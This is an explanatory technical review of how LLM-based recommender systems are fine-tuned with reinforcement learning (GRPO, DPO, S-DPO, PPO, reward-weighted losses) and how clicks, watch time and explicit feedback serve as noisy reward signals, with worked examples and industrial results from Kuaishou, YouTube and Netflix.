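# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language-model recommenders: rewards, preference signals and reward collapse

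## How a language model recommends items and how reinforcement learning tunes it

A recommender system picks a few items from a catalogue, such as videos or products, to show a particular person. The classic technique is collaborative filtering, which infers taste from who interacted with what. If many people who buy a certain printer also buy the same ink cartridge later, the system offers that cartridge to the next buyer of the printer, without any information about what ink is. Most such systems learn an embedding (a list of numbers) for every user and every item, and look for items whose embeddings are close to the user's. In large services, a retrieval stage narrows the catalogue to some hundreds of candidates, and a separate ranking model then orders them.

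These systems identify each item by an arbitrary number, such as book #892 or movie #4200 (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026, *IDs That Mean Something*). These numbers make lookup exact, but nothing the system learns about movie #4200 carries over to a similar film. The system has therefore learned nothing about a new release with no viewers, which is the "cold-start" problem. The table of embeddings also grows with the catalogue.

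An LLM-based recommender generates a short string of tokens that names the next item, instead of looking the item up. It generates these tokens much as a chatbot generates its next word. Some of these recommenders start from a pretrained language model, while others use a language model's architecture but train only on item tokens.

### From a history to an item

The string of tokens is usually a semantic ID. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) brought semantic IDs to generative recommendation with a model called TIGER. A text encoder turns a product's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and a second network compresses it. The method then finds the nearest match in a codebook of 256 reference vectors, and the position of that match becomes the first code. It subtracts the match from the product's vector, looks up the remainder in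 a second codebook, then subtracts again and searches a third. The three codes form an ID such as (7, 1, 4). Early codes capture the broad category and later ones the detail, so the product with ID (10, 21, 35) should be more similar to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). What the model learns about one product therefore helps it recommend similar products, including newly listed ones.

Codes built from content alone miss the patterns in user behavior that collaborative filtering captures. Newer systems include these patterns when building the codes. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's Gemini language model to recommend YouTube videos, and trains its codes so that videos people tend to watch together have similar codes.

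Suppose a shopper has bought a printer, a ream of paper and a stapler. If each item has three codes, this history becomes nine tokens, which go into the model with a short instruction. The model gives a probability for every first code, then for every second code given the first, then for every third code given the first two. If the codes for black ink get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the ink's probability is their product, 0.06. A procedure called beam search keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step and ends with a ranked list of complete IDs, which a lookup table turns back into products. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source recommender, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, that keeps 16 IDs at each step.

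An ID doesn't always correspond to exactly one item. Some combinations of codes match no item. MiniOneRec blocks them by allowing only tokens that continue a real ID, while He and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of PLUM's IDs are invalid after fine-tuning. Other IDs match several items. Rajput and colleagues append a fourth code to separate such items. But in the data that the short-video company Kuaishou released for its *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), between 16% and 25% of IDs, depending on the domain, stand for more than one item. When the model generates one of these IDs, a separate rule has to choose the item.

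The alternative to semantic IDs is to write the item's title in plain words, as Ding, Bao and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation*. A pretrained language model has already learned those words, whereas semantic IDs are a new vocabulary. Kuaishou's OneRec team argues against text in its *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) because descriptions make the input very long when a user has a long history, and a fluent description may not match any item in the catalogue. For scale, PLUM fits about 100 recent watches and some other features into 1,536 tokens. The literature review in *ReCast* (2026) reports that most of the field has moved from text towards IDs.

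### Language models and item-token models

Much of the industrial evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Kuaishou's OneRec. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Transformer of up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on item tokens from viewing logs, so it was not a language model in the ordinary sense. The report lists integration with language models as future work. The same team then built OneRec-Think, OpenOneRec and OneReason, which combine semantic IDs with natural language. OneReason is built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and is now used in Kuaishou's advertising.

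Engineers add the codes to the language model's vocabulary as new words, then continue pre-training the model on user histories and item descriptions. PLUM uses equal parts of each, about 260 billion tokens in total.

He and colleagues tested how much the language model's weights contribute by starting from either random or Gemini weights, with and without continued pre-training on YouTube data. They measured recall in the first ten results, which is roughly how often the right video is among them. Recall was 0.19 with neither Gemini weights nor continued pre-training, 0.23 with Gemini weights alone, 0.27 with continued pre-training alone and 0.28 with both. Gemini weights therefore raised recall by 0.04 without continued pre-training, but by only 0.01 with it.

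On a small Amazon dataset of industrial products, Kong and colleagues found a wider gap, 0.155 with pretrained Qwen weights against 0.113 with random ones. But the model trained from scratch also skipped the training tasks that tie codes to text, so the pretrained weights may not account for the whole gap. These comparisons give some reason to think that results from item-token models like OneRec will carry over to recommenders built on language models on platforms with enormous logs, but weaker reason to think so where data are scarce.

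### What supervised fine-tuning learns

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to make each logged item more probable after the history that preceded it. If the shopper's log shows black ink after the printer, the paper and the stapler, SFT makes the codes for black ink more probable after those three items. It does this by maximising log π(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the history, *y* is the logged next item and π is the policy. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the recommender treated as a probability distribution over items, given a user's history.

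The problem is that the logs contain clicks only on items that an earlier recommender showed. The *OneRec Technical Report* concludes that a model which merely fits that recommender's selections cannot do better than the system that made them. Ding and colleagues add that imitation carries over biases, such as favouring popular items. SFT also cannot distinguish a near miss from an irrelevant item, as the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* points out, because its loss singles out one right answer and treats toner and a garden hose as equally wrong.

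Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems less limited at YouTube. PLUM uses SFT without reinforcement learning, yet its recommendations of long-form videos spread over 2.6 times as many titles as those of the production retrieval model, and people clicked on them 1.42 times as often. Similar items share codes, which probably helps because it lets the model generalise beyond the exact items in the log. He and colleagues also use a handcrafted reward to choose which clicks to train on, so PLUM does not purely imitate the log.

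Despite its limits, SFT has to come before reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues point out that a general-purpose language model guessing at items from a large catalogue would almost never earn a reward, which would leave reinforcement learning with almost no signal to learn from.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Return to the shopper with the printer. One training step has four parts.

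1. Sample. The policy generates several items for the same history, say black ink, toner, envelopes and a desk lamp. Each sampled recommendation is a rollout, and the four together are a group.
2. Score. Each rollout receives a reward, which is a single number. The simplest rule gives 1 to the item that matches the logged next purchase and 0 to anything else. Black ink gets 1 and the other three get 0.
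3. Compare. The average reward in the group is 0.25. Black ink stands 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. This difference is the advantage. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also divides it by the group's standard deviation.
4. Update. The weights shift so that black ink becomes more probable after this history and the other three less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Usually a penalty also holds the policy close to the SFT model.

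Then the procedure moves on to other users. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one pass over the data takes about 1,700 steps, with 32 prompts per step and groups of 16.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own wrong answers. Here the model guessed toner, envelopes and the lamp, and the update specifically lowers the probability of each. If none of the four rollouts is black ink, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

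This exploration lets the policy sample an item that no earlier recommender showed the shopper, but when the reward is for matching the log, only the logged item can earn it. Exploration then changes which unrewarded items the update makes less likely. Ding and colleagues present exploration as the way past imitation, which is only partly right with this reward.

Further improvement requires a reward that doesn't come from the log. OneRec gets it from a reward model, which is trained to predict how a user would respond to an item. The policy generates 512 videos for each of 1% of the users in its training stream. The reward model scores all of them, including videos the user has never seen, so the log no longer limits which videos can earn a high reward. The trainer sends updated weights to the sampling service every 1,000 steps. What the policy learns is now only as good as the reward model's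 predictions.

The models met so far differ on all of these points:

| Model | Described by | Starting weights | How it names an item | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | Rajput and colleagues | random | semantic ID | none used |
| PLUM | He and colleagues | Gemini | semantic ID | none used |
| OneRec (2025) | *OneRec Technical Report* | random | semantic ID | mainly a reward model's score |
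| OpenOneRec | *OpenOneRec Technical Report* | Qwen3 | semantic ID | match with a logged item |
| MiniOneRec | Kong and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | semantic ID | match with the logged item, plus a ranking penalty |
| RISER | Ding and colleagues | pretrained language model | title | match with the logged item |

### Why mathematics is easier

GRPO comes from training language models on reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. If 15 of 16 sampled answers differ from the correct one, those 15 are wrong and should become less likely.

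Recommendation has no such checker. The log records only one next purchase, here ink, though the shopper may have welcomed toner just as much. Chen and colleagues stress that the candidates counted as wrong are among the model's most plausible alternatives, and are often what other users with similar histories chose next. Penalising toner for this shopper can therefore make the model less likely to recommend it to a similar shopper who wanted it.

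Feedback is also missing for nearly the whole catalogue, because a user can react to a video only if some system showed it to them. A proof, by contrast, is right or wrong whether or not anyone has read it. Training has no observed reactions to the items a user was never shown, so it has to either count them as misses or rely on predictions.

A maths answer has only one property to reward, but a short video has several. A viewer may click on it and leave after two seconds, or watch for a minute without giving it a like. The *OneRec Technical Report* counts hundreds of goals at Kuaishou alone, from users, creators and the platform, and some of them compete. The update needs one advantage per rollout, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a like relative to a minute of watch time.

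### Offline and online measures

Offline measures test a model on held-out logs. The hit rate, HR@K or hit@K, is the share of test cases in which the logged next item appears among the model's first K results. With a single target per case, it equals recall at K. With several targets, it can be higher than recall because finding any one of them counts as a hit. In the short-video test of the *OpenOneRec Technical Report*, where each user has 8.6 later videos on average, the strongest model finds at least one of them in its first 32 results for 21% of users but recovers only 3.7% of all the later videos.

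NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on position. With one target item, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the first K results and zero otherwise, so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place a third. The reported figure is the average over test cases.

The choice of K depends on how the recommender is used. If it picks the items shown on screen, about ten results matter. If it handles retrieval, it passes on far more, up to 1,500 at the shopping platform Taobao. Chen and colleagues found that better results in the top ten can come with worse results further down the list.

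Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations, so it is low when everyone gets the same few items, which HR and NDCG don't measure. A single appearance is enough for an item to count, so coverage can overstate how varied the recommendations are. He and colleagues use a stricter measure, the number of distinct videos needed to account for 95% of everything the recommender shows. The 2.6-fold figure for PLUM uses this count.

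All offline accuracy measures rely on logs, so a model gets no credit for recommending a good item that the old recommender never showed. An online A/B test avoids this by serving the new model to a random share of live users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. OneRec's test used 5% of traffic for a week and tracked time spent in the app and a seven-day "lifetime" metric. The effects that matter in such tests are tiny by offline standards. At Kuaishou's scale, a 0.1% change in app time is statistically significant. When He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to YouTube's pool, they gave the existing model the same number of extra slots in the control group, so that a gain could not come from having more candidates. A/B tests still measure only behaviour, and people may spend longer in an app without being glad they did.

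### Four failures called collapse

Papers on this training use "collapse" or similar terms for failures that have little in common. In reward-signal collapse, different rewards or combinations of rewards produce the same advantage, so the update treats them alike. In objective domination, one reward component, usually the one with the largest variance, determines nearly all of the advantage. In exposure collapse, recommendations concentrate on a few items across users, even when accuracy barely changes. In training collapse, gradients explode or performance falls sharply during training.

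## The training algorithms: preference pairs, group comparison and weighted losses

Large recommenders used reinforcement learning before they used language models. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a YouTube model that chose among millions of videos. The team trained it with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. The logged actions came from older recommenders, so the team applied an off-policy correction, which multiplies each logged example by π(*a* | *s*) / π_b(*a* | *s*), the new policy's probability of showing video *a* to a user in state *s* divided by the old system's. Videos that the old system rarely showed then count for more. In a live test, the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos nearly tripled.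 Watch time didn't change significantly, but it rose by 0.85% after a further correction for showing several videos at once. The team ruled out "proximal" methods, which limit how far each update can move the policy, because catalogues and tastes change fast while feedback arrives slowly. OneRec now uses a proximal method, with a reward model's instant predictions in place of users' reactions.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, shows that these training methods share one form. Each moves the weights along the gradient of log π(*y* | *x*), where *y* is an output for a history *x*, multiplied by a coefficient. A negative coefficient makes the output less probable. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and how the coefficient is set. In SFT, the outputs come from logged data and the coefficient is always 1.

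### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs, each made of a preferred output *w* and a rejected output *l* for the same history. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed it as a shortcut for training language models on human preferences. The usual procedure was to train a reward model on the pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. That second stage maximises the average of

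*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *r* is the reward and π_ref is a reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, retrace how DPO avoids the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

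π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*, so every policy implies a reward for every item. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring *w* to *l* is σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where σ is the logistic function. *Z* is the same for both outputs and cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only probabilities:

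DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*)) )

Suppose black ink is preferred to a desk lamp, and β is 1. The reference model gives ink a probability of 0.06 and the lamp 0.02. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Later the policy gives ink 0.09 and the lamp 0.01. The difference inside the brackets is now log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3, so σ is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The coefficient on each gradient falls in size from 0.5 to 0.25, so DPO changes the policy less for pairs it has already learned.

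A log contains one purchase and thousands of items that the shopper didn't buy. DPO compares the purchase with one of them, whereas S-DPO, by Chen, Tan and colleagues, compares it with several. If *s*(*y*) stands for the implied reward β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), then

S-DPO loss = −log( exp *s*(*w*) / (exp *s*(*w*) + Σ exp *s*(*l*)) )

where the sum runs over the rejected items. With one rejected item, this is the DPO loss again. With several, each takes a share of the downward push in proportion to exp *s*(*l*). If toner has risen to 1.2 times its reference probability while envelopes have fallen to 0.8 times and the lamp to 0.5 times, toner takes 48% of the push, envelopes 32% and the lamp 20%. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe this as focusing on hard negatives, the wrong items that the model is most likely to choose. But *s* measures how much an item's probability has changed since SFT,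 not how high it is. At the start of training every ratio is 1, so toner and the lamp get the same push.

The S-DPO paper tests the method on a pretrained language model that picks one title from a list of candidates in its prompt. On MovieLens, the model picked the right title 52.6% of the time when trained with S-DPO and three negatives, against 49.5% with DPO and one negative. On Goodreads the figures were 66.6% and 63.8%. But DPO reached 66.3% on Goodreads when it trained on three separate pairs per history, so nearly all of the gain there came from the extra negatives rather than the new loss. S-DPO needs less compute, though, because it processes four titles per history, while three DPO pairs need six. On a third dataset, LastFM, accuracy kept rising up to 15 negatives, the largest number tested.

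S-DPO draws its negatives at random, so the log doesn't show that the shopper ever turned down the lamp. Real comparisons are hard to get, because a recommender usually has only one chance to show its results for each request. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, the first paper on Kuaishou's model, therefore made the pairs with a reward model. Their OneRec is an item-token model with a billion parameters, and it generates a session of five videos at a time. Their "iterative preference alignment" works as follows:

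1. For a random 1% of training examples, the current model generates 128 sessions by beam search.
2. A reward model scores each session, using predictions of watch time, views, follows and likes.
3. The session with the highest score becomes *w* and the one with the lowest becomes *l*.
4. A new model starts from the current one's weights and trains on the SFT loss plus the DPO loss, with the current model as π_ref.

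The new model then generates the next round's pairs. Because π_ref changes every round, DPO's penalty doesn't keep the policy near the original model, and only the SFT loss does.

Offline, the mean predicted watch-time score rose from 0.099 to 0.103, about the same as with S-DPO. The maximum rose much more, from 0.153 to 0.193, compared with 0.158 for S-DPO. But the same reward model chose the pairs and graded the results, so the test mostly shows that training raised the score it optimized. A live test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic is better evidence. In that test, OneRec raised total watch time over the existing system by 1.21% without alignment and by 1.68% with it. The maximum predicted like probability nearly doubled offline, but Deng and colleagues report that the live system was weak on likes and similar interactions.

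Making preference pairs for 5% of examples instead of 1% took five times the GPU capacity for generation, but the 1% setting reached about 95% of the best performance observed.

### PPO and GRPO

OneRec's alignment with DPO generates 128 sessions but trains on only two of them, and DPO ignores how much their rewards differ. Policy-gradient methods can use every sampled output and the size of its reward.

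The standard method for language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples outputs, scores them, and maximises the average of

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

Here *A* is the advantage and ρ is the probability ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. The clip function limits ρ to a band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that maximising ρ*A* without a limit would lead to excessively large updates.

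PPO computes advantages by comparing rewards with the predictions of a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* objects that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper adds that the value model has to predict accurately at every token, although usually only the finished output gets a score.

GRPO does without the value model, because the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. In a group of *G* outputs, the advantage of output *i* is

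*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the output gets this same advantage. The full objective is the average, over inputs, of

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σₜ ( min( ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*ᵢ ) − β*D*ᵢₜ )

where *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in output *i*, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio for its *t*-th token. The last term is the KL penalty. GRPO estimates it for each token as

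*D* = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives the first code of black ink a probability of 0.4 and the policy now gives it 0.6, *D* is 0.07. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and set β to 0.04. GRPO raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### A group of four, worked by hand

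Suppose the policy samples the same four items for the shopper as before, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1.

| Item | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ink | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Toner | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Envelopes | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| Desk lamp | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean average 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.316. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the last column. Toner now becomes more probable. If the reward were 1 for matching the log and 0 otherwise, toner's advantage would be −0.58.

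The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.54, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.46 would give exactly the same advantages, although the reward model barely distinguishes the items. The division causes a more serious problem when the reward has several components, which decoupled normalisation is meant to solve.

The *OneRec Technical Report* computes one ratio for the whole item, not one per token. Suppose ink's probability was 0.06 when the policy sampled it and is now 0.075, so ρ is 1.25. With ε at 0.2, the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.26, which is smaller than the unclipped 1.25 × 1.26, so the objective uses the clipped term. Because that term is constant, this rollout no longer pushes ink's probability up. The same ε is looser when applied to each token. If each of ink's three codes became 8% more probable, the item's ratio would be 1.08³, or about 1.26, and would be clipped, but each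 code's own ratio would be 1.08, well below the limit of 1.2.

When the advantage is negative, clipping limits the update in only one direction. Once the lamp's probability has fallen by more than 20%, this rollout stops pushing it down. But if updates for other shoppers have raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the push is 2.5 times as strong as at the start. Nothing limits this multiplier, and it can make gradients explode, so OneRec's variant of GRPO, ECPO, adds a cap.

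The clip matters more when the samples are older. *DeepSeekMath* makes a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio is still 1 when it computes the gradient. OneRec's sampling service can be up to 1,000 steps behind the trainer, so its ratios can move away from 1. OneRec drops the KL penalty because it relies on the loss from simultaneous SFT to keep the model stable.

Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *RecLLM-R1*, apply GRPO to a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and argue that it suits recommendation better than PPO or DPO. They say that when a good recommendation has to be accurate, varied and commercially useful, it is easier to judge which of two is better than to give either an exact score. This is a fair argument against training a value model, but a weaker one for GRPO, which still needs a numerical reward for every output. The advantages in the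 table depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to variety.

### Group size and search strategy at Kuaishou

The *OneRec Technical Report* measured the effect of group size in live tests of the item-token model. The only reward was the predicted probability that the user views the video. At serving time the model generated 128 candidates. The figures are changes relative to Kuaishou's traditional recommender.

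| Group size | Time in app | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | +1.11% | +4.61% | −12.75% |
| 128 | +1.49% | +5.22% | −15.06% |
| 512 | +1.82% | +5.73% | −15.49% |
| 2048 | +1.78% | +5.84% | −15.49% |

Increasing the group size from 128 to 512 helped, but another fourfold increase added almost nothing. The team suggests that the model's candidates may not be diverse enough for a wider search to find better videos. It recommends a group about four times as large as the number of candidates generated at serving time. This recommendation is based on one serving setting, so it's only a reasonable starting point.

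The team also compared random sampling with beam search for generating the group. Random sampling, the usual method in language-model training, draws each token from the most probable ones, using cut-offs known as top-k and top-p. Time in the app rose by 1.16% over the traditional recommender with random sampling and by 1.76% with beam search. Watch time rose by 4.45% and 5.35%, respectively. According to the report, beam search did better because semantic IDs form a tree, which it explores systematically. Another likely reason is that beam search never returns the same ID twice, whereas many of the 512 random draws can land on the same few probable items.

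GRPO's objective assumes that the group is a random sample from the policy, but a beam-search group contains only items the policy already ranks highly. Its mean reward is therefore probably above the policy's true average, so an item can get a negative advantage even if it is better than the policy's average recommendation. Judging by the live results, this bias matters less in practice than covering more good candidates.

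The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on how many candidates the model generates at serving time. It added 0.49 percentage points to time in the app with 32 candidates, 0.38 with 128 and 0.09 with 512. When the model generates hundreds of videos, the good ones are probably already among them. Reinforcement learning moves them towards the top, which is most useful where generating many candidates takes too much computation.

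### Reward-weighted losses

Rewards can also go straight into supervised training. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranking model at Netflix that starts from a pretrained language model and reads each member's history as text. It doesn't generate titles token by token. An added scoring layer rates the whole catalogue in one pass, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a logged engagement with title *y*, the ranking loss is

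−*v* · log π(*y* | *x*)

where *v* is a weight that comes from separate reward models. This is the SFT loss with a coefficient of *v* instead of 1. Some of the reward models estimate whether an engagement tends to precede good long-term outcomes, such as members coming back or exploring more of the catalogue. Others rebalance the training data between films, games and live events, or between new and old titles.

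Li, Houthooft and colleagues prefer this to full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and has less training overhead. They don't claim that it gives better recommendations. In preliminary experiments, methods such as GRPO improved on supervised fine-tuning, though the paper gives no figures. The team left these methods for future work because of their training overhead. This overhead matters more at Netflix because the ranking stage needs frequent retraining, and the overhead would recur each time. On the day the underlying model's training data ends, this stage improves offline ranking by 35–50%. Two weeks later, the improvement is about 80% because the underlying model has gone stale.

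In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix traffic, GenRec improved the company's core online metric by 0.006%, which was statistically significant. The test compared GenRec with the existing production ranker, so it can't show how much the reward weights contributed.

The weakness of this approach is that the old system still determines which examples are in the log. If nothing else constrains the model, the weighted loss is lowest when each item's probability is proportional to its average weight times its frequency in the log. Chen, Beutel and colleagues simulated the problem with ten items whose rewards were 1 to 10. The old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Weighting the log by reward alone gives the best item a probability of 4.5%, while the items with rewards of 5 and 6 are the most probable, at 13.6% each. With the off-policy correction, the new policy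 learned to choose the best item.

GenRec's rebalancing weights can compensate for some of this, but only for imbalances that the team has noticed and chosen to correct. The off-policy correction is more general, but when the old system almost never showed an item, the ratio becomes very large and a few chance clicks can dominate training. YouTube capped the ratio at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

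### What each method needs, and what it can discover

| Method | Training data | Main costs beyond SFT | Can a never-shown item become a positive example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | logged item plus random negatives | reference model, several items per history | no |
| OneRec's iterative alignment | best and worst of 128 generated sessions | generation, reward model | yes |
| PPO | fresh samples | generation, reward, value model | yes, with a reward model |
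| GRPO | groups of fresh samples | generation, reward | yes, with a reward model |
| GenRec's weighted loss | logged engagements | reward-model weights | no |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | logged recommendations and rewards | model of the old system's choices | no |

The discovery of never-shown items depends more on where the outputs and rewards come from than on the algorithm. DPO can't directly promote such an item if its preferred outputs come from the log, but it can in OneRec, where the model generates both outputs and a reward model chooses between them. S-DPO is the least favourable to never-shown items because they can enter its training only as negatives. Under any of these methods, a never-shown item can still benefit indirectly, because raising the probability of one item also raises that of others with similar codes or descriptions. Off-policy correction helps items that the old system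 rarely showed, but not those it never showed, because they have no logged examples to reweight.

Generating fresh samples has limits too. OneRec's beam search returns only videos to which the policy already assigns fairly high probability, and the policy learned those probabilities from the old system's logs. The reward model then has to score videos for which it may have been trained on little or no feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open the related question of how well a policy trained on pairs generalises beyond its training data, compared with one trained with an explicit reward function.

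Training on fresh samples also doesn't ensure that a policy maximises long-term reward. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue that systems such as OneRec align the policy with the reward model instead. OneRec's version of GRPO treats each recommendation as a separate decision, so later effects count only if the reward model predicts them. They update the YouTube approach for a music recommender that matches user and track embeddings rather than generating tokens. Each track gets credit for later likes and listening in the same session, discounted by 10% per step, so a like two tracks later counts for 0.81. The correction multiplies the probability ratios of several successive recommendations, where YouTube used only the current one. Using logs and a model of user feedback rather than live users, they estimate that this method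 earns more reward per session than predicting the next item.

None of this shows which algorithm gives the best recommendations. Kuaishou moved from DPO pairs to a variant of GRPO between its two 2025 papers on OneRec, but it also changed the reward and switched from generating whole sessions to generating single videos, so the larger gains in the second paper can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

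## Clicks, watch time and explicit feedback as preference signals

Whichever fine-tuning algorithm is used, the reward is usually based on user actions, such as clicking, pressing like or watching for 18 seconds. Reward models are trained on the same actions. These actions are only indirect evidence of preference, and they differ in how often they occur and in what else can cause them.

The largest public log of short-video viewing comes from VK, a Russian social network. It covers 40.8 billion exposures over six months, where an exposure is one user seeing one video. The totals that Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) report in *VK-LSVD* give these rates:

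| Signal | Share of exposures |
|---|---|
| Watch time | 100% (21 seconds on average) |
| Like | 2.9% |
| Opening the comments | 1.2% |
| Share | 0.64% |
| Click on the author's profile | 0.21% |
| Bookmark | 0.10% |
| Dislike | 0.03% |

Users pressed like about 99 times for every dislike. Most users rarely like anything, and a small group accounts for most of the engagement. The log has no count of follows or written comments, but written comments are probably much rarer than visits to the comment section. *PersonaAct* (2026) recorded 1,719 video views by two people, who commented or shared in only 0.3% of them.

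In the Kuaishou data behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), only about 29% of users gave any explicit negative feedback, such as pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report", even though users watched more than 7,000 videos each on average after some filtering of the data.

### Clicks

How much a click reveals about a user's interest depends on the app's layout. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Kuaishou's two main layouts. In one, users scroll through thumbnails and click on the video they want, so a click is important evidence of interest. In the other, videos play automatically without a click, so viewing time becomes an important signal instead.

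People pay more attention to items near the top of a list, regardless of relevance. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists this position bias among the main distortions in recommendation data. Suppose a shop displays toner first and ink fifth, and shoppers want both equally. Toner gets more clicks, so a model that learns from raw clicks puts it first again. Toner then gets more clicks again, which makes the ranking seem correct.

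A missing click is ambiguous because users can't click on items that the old system never showed them, a problem called exposure bias. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the common shortcut of labeling every observed interaction positive and everything else negative. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid items that the old system didn't show, including good ones.

One way to reduce the problem is to take negatives only from products the shopper was shown. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) do this in *RedMall*, an item-token model for shopping on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Its loss treats a product that was shown but not clicked as negative feedback. This is better evidence than a lack of exposure, but it brings back position bias, because a shopper may not have noticed the fifth product on the page. In live tests, RedMall raised the click-through rate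 of shopping adverts by 0.59% and sales in ordinary recommendations by 1.08%. The tests covered the whole system, including a new architecture, so they don't isolate the effect of the negatives.

Showing videos at random removes exposure bias. For about two weeks in 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced some of the videos in Kuaishou users' feeds with random ones from a pool of 7,583, and collected 1.2 million reactions from 27,285 users. The existing recommender therefore didn't affect which of these videos got feedback. But the same users' ordinary logs cover 32 million videos, so the random data are more useful for checking a model than for training one on the full catalogue.

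Even a click on a prominently placed item may show only that its title or cover appealed to the user, who sees the content only after clicking. In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) argue that a model trained to predict clicks therefore learns to emphasise titles and covers and neglect content. It then recommends misleading items more often, and the extra clicks they receive reinforce this bias in the next round of training. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) calls clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of recommender misalignment and notes that Facebook used the ratio of clicks to shares to suppress it.

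Wang and colleagues correct for clickbait using clicks as the only feedback. Their model, a conventional recommender, scores each item once with all its features and once with only its title and cover, then subtracts the second score from the first. A video with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 ends up with 0.2, so it now ranks below a video with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, which ends up with 0.4. On two public datasets, this method improved the ranking of items that users had clicked on and then liked. However, it also lowers the score of a video whose attractive title describes it accurately.

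### Watch time

Watch time helps identify some clickbait, since disappointed viewers leave after a few seconds. But it is distorted mainly by video length, because long videos collect more seconds. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) show in *DVR* that this bias can badly mislead a model. They trained seven conventional recommenders to predict watch time on data from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service, and compared them with two trivial rules.

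| Recommender | Watch time of top results | Videos watched for under 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 117.4 | 3,850 |
| Always the longest videos | 202.9 | 3,679 |
| Best of the seven models by watch time | 206.1 | 3,550 |

The best model beat a rule of always recommending the longest video by less than 2% on watch time, and it produced only 8% fewer immediate exits than random choice. The models exaggerated the bias in their data, predicting too much time for long videos and too little for short ones. Zheng and colleagues divided the creators into two equal groups by the average length of their videos, and a model trained on watch time gave the long-video half over 80% of its recommendations.

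Dividing watch time by the video's length creates the opposite bias, toward short videos. A viewer who gives every video ten seconds completes a ten-second clip but only a sixth of a one-minute video. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) points out that someone who finishes a short video might have kept watching if it had been longer, so their recorded watch time understates their interest.

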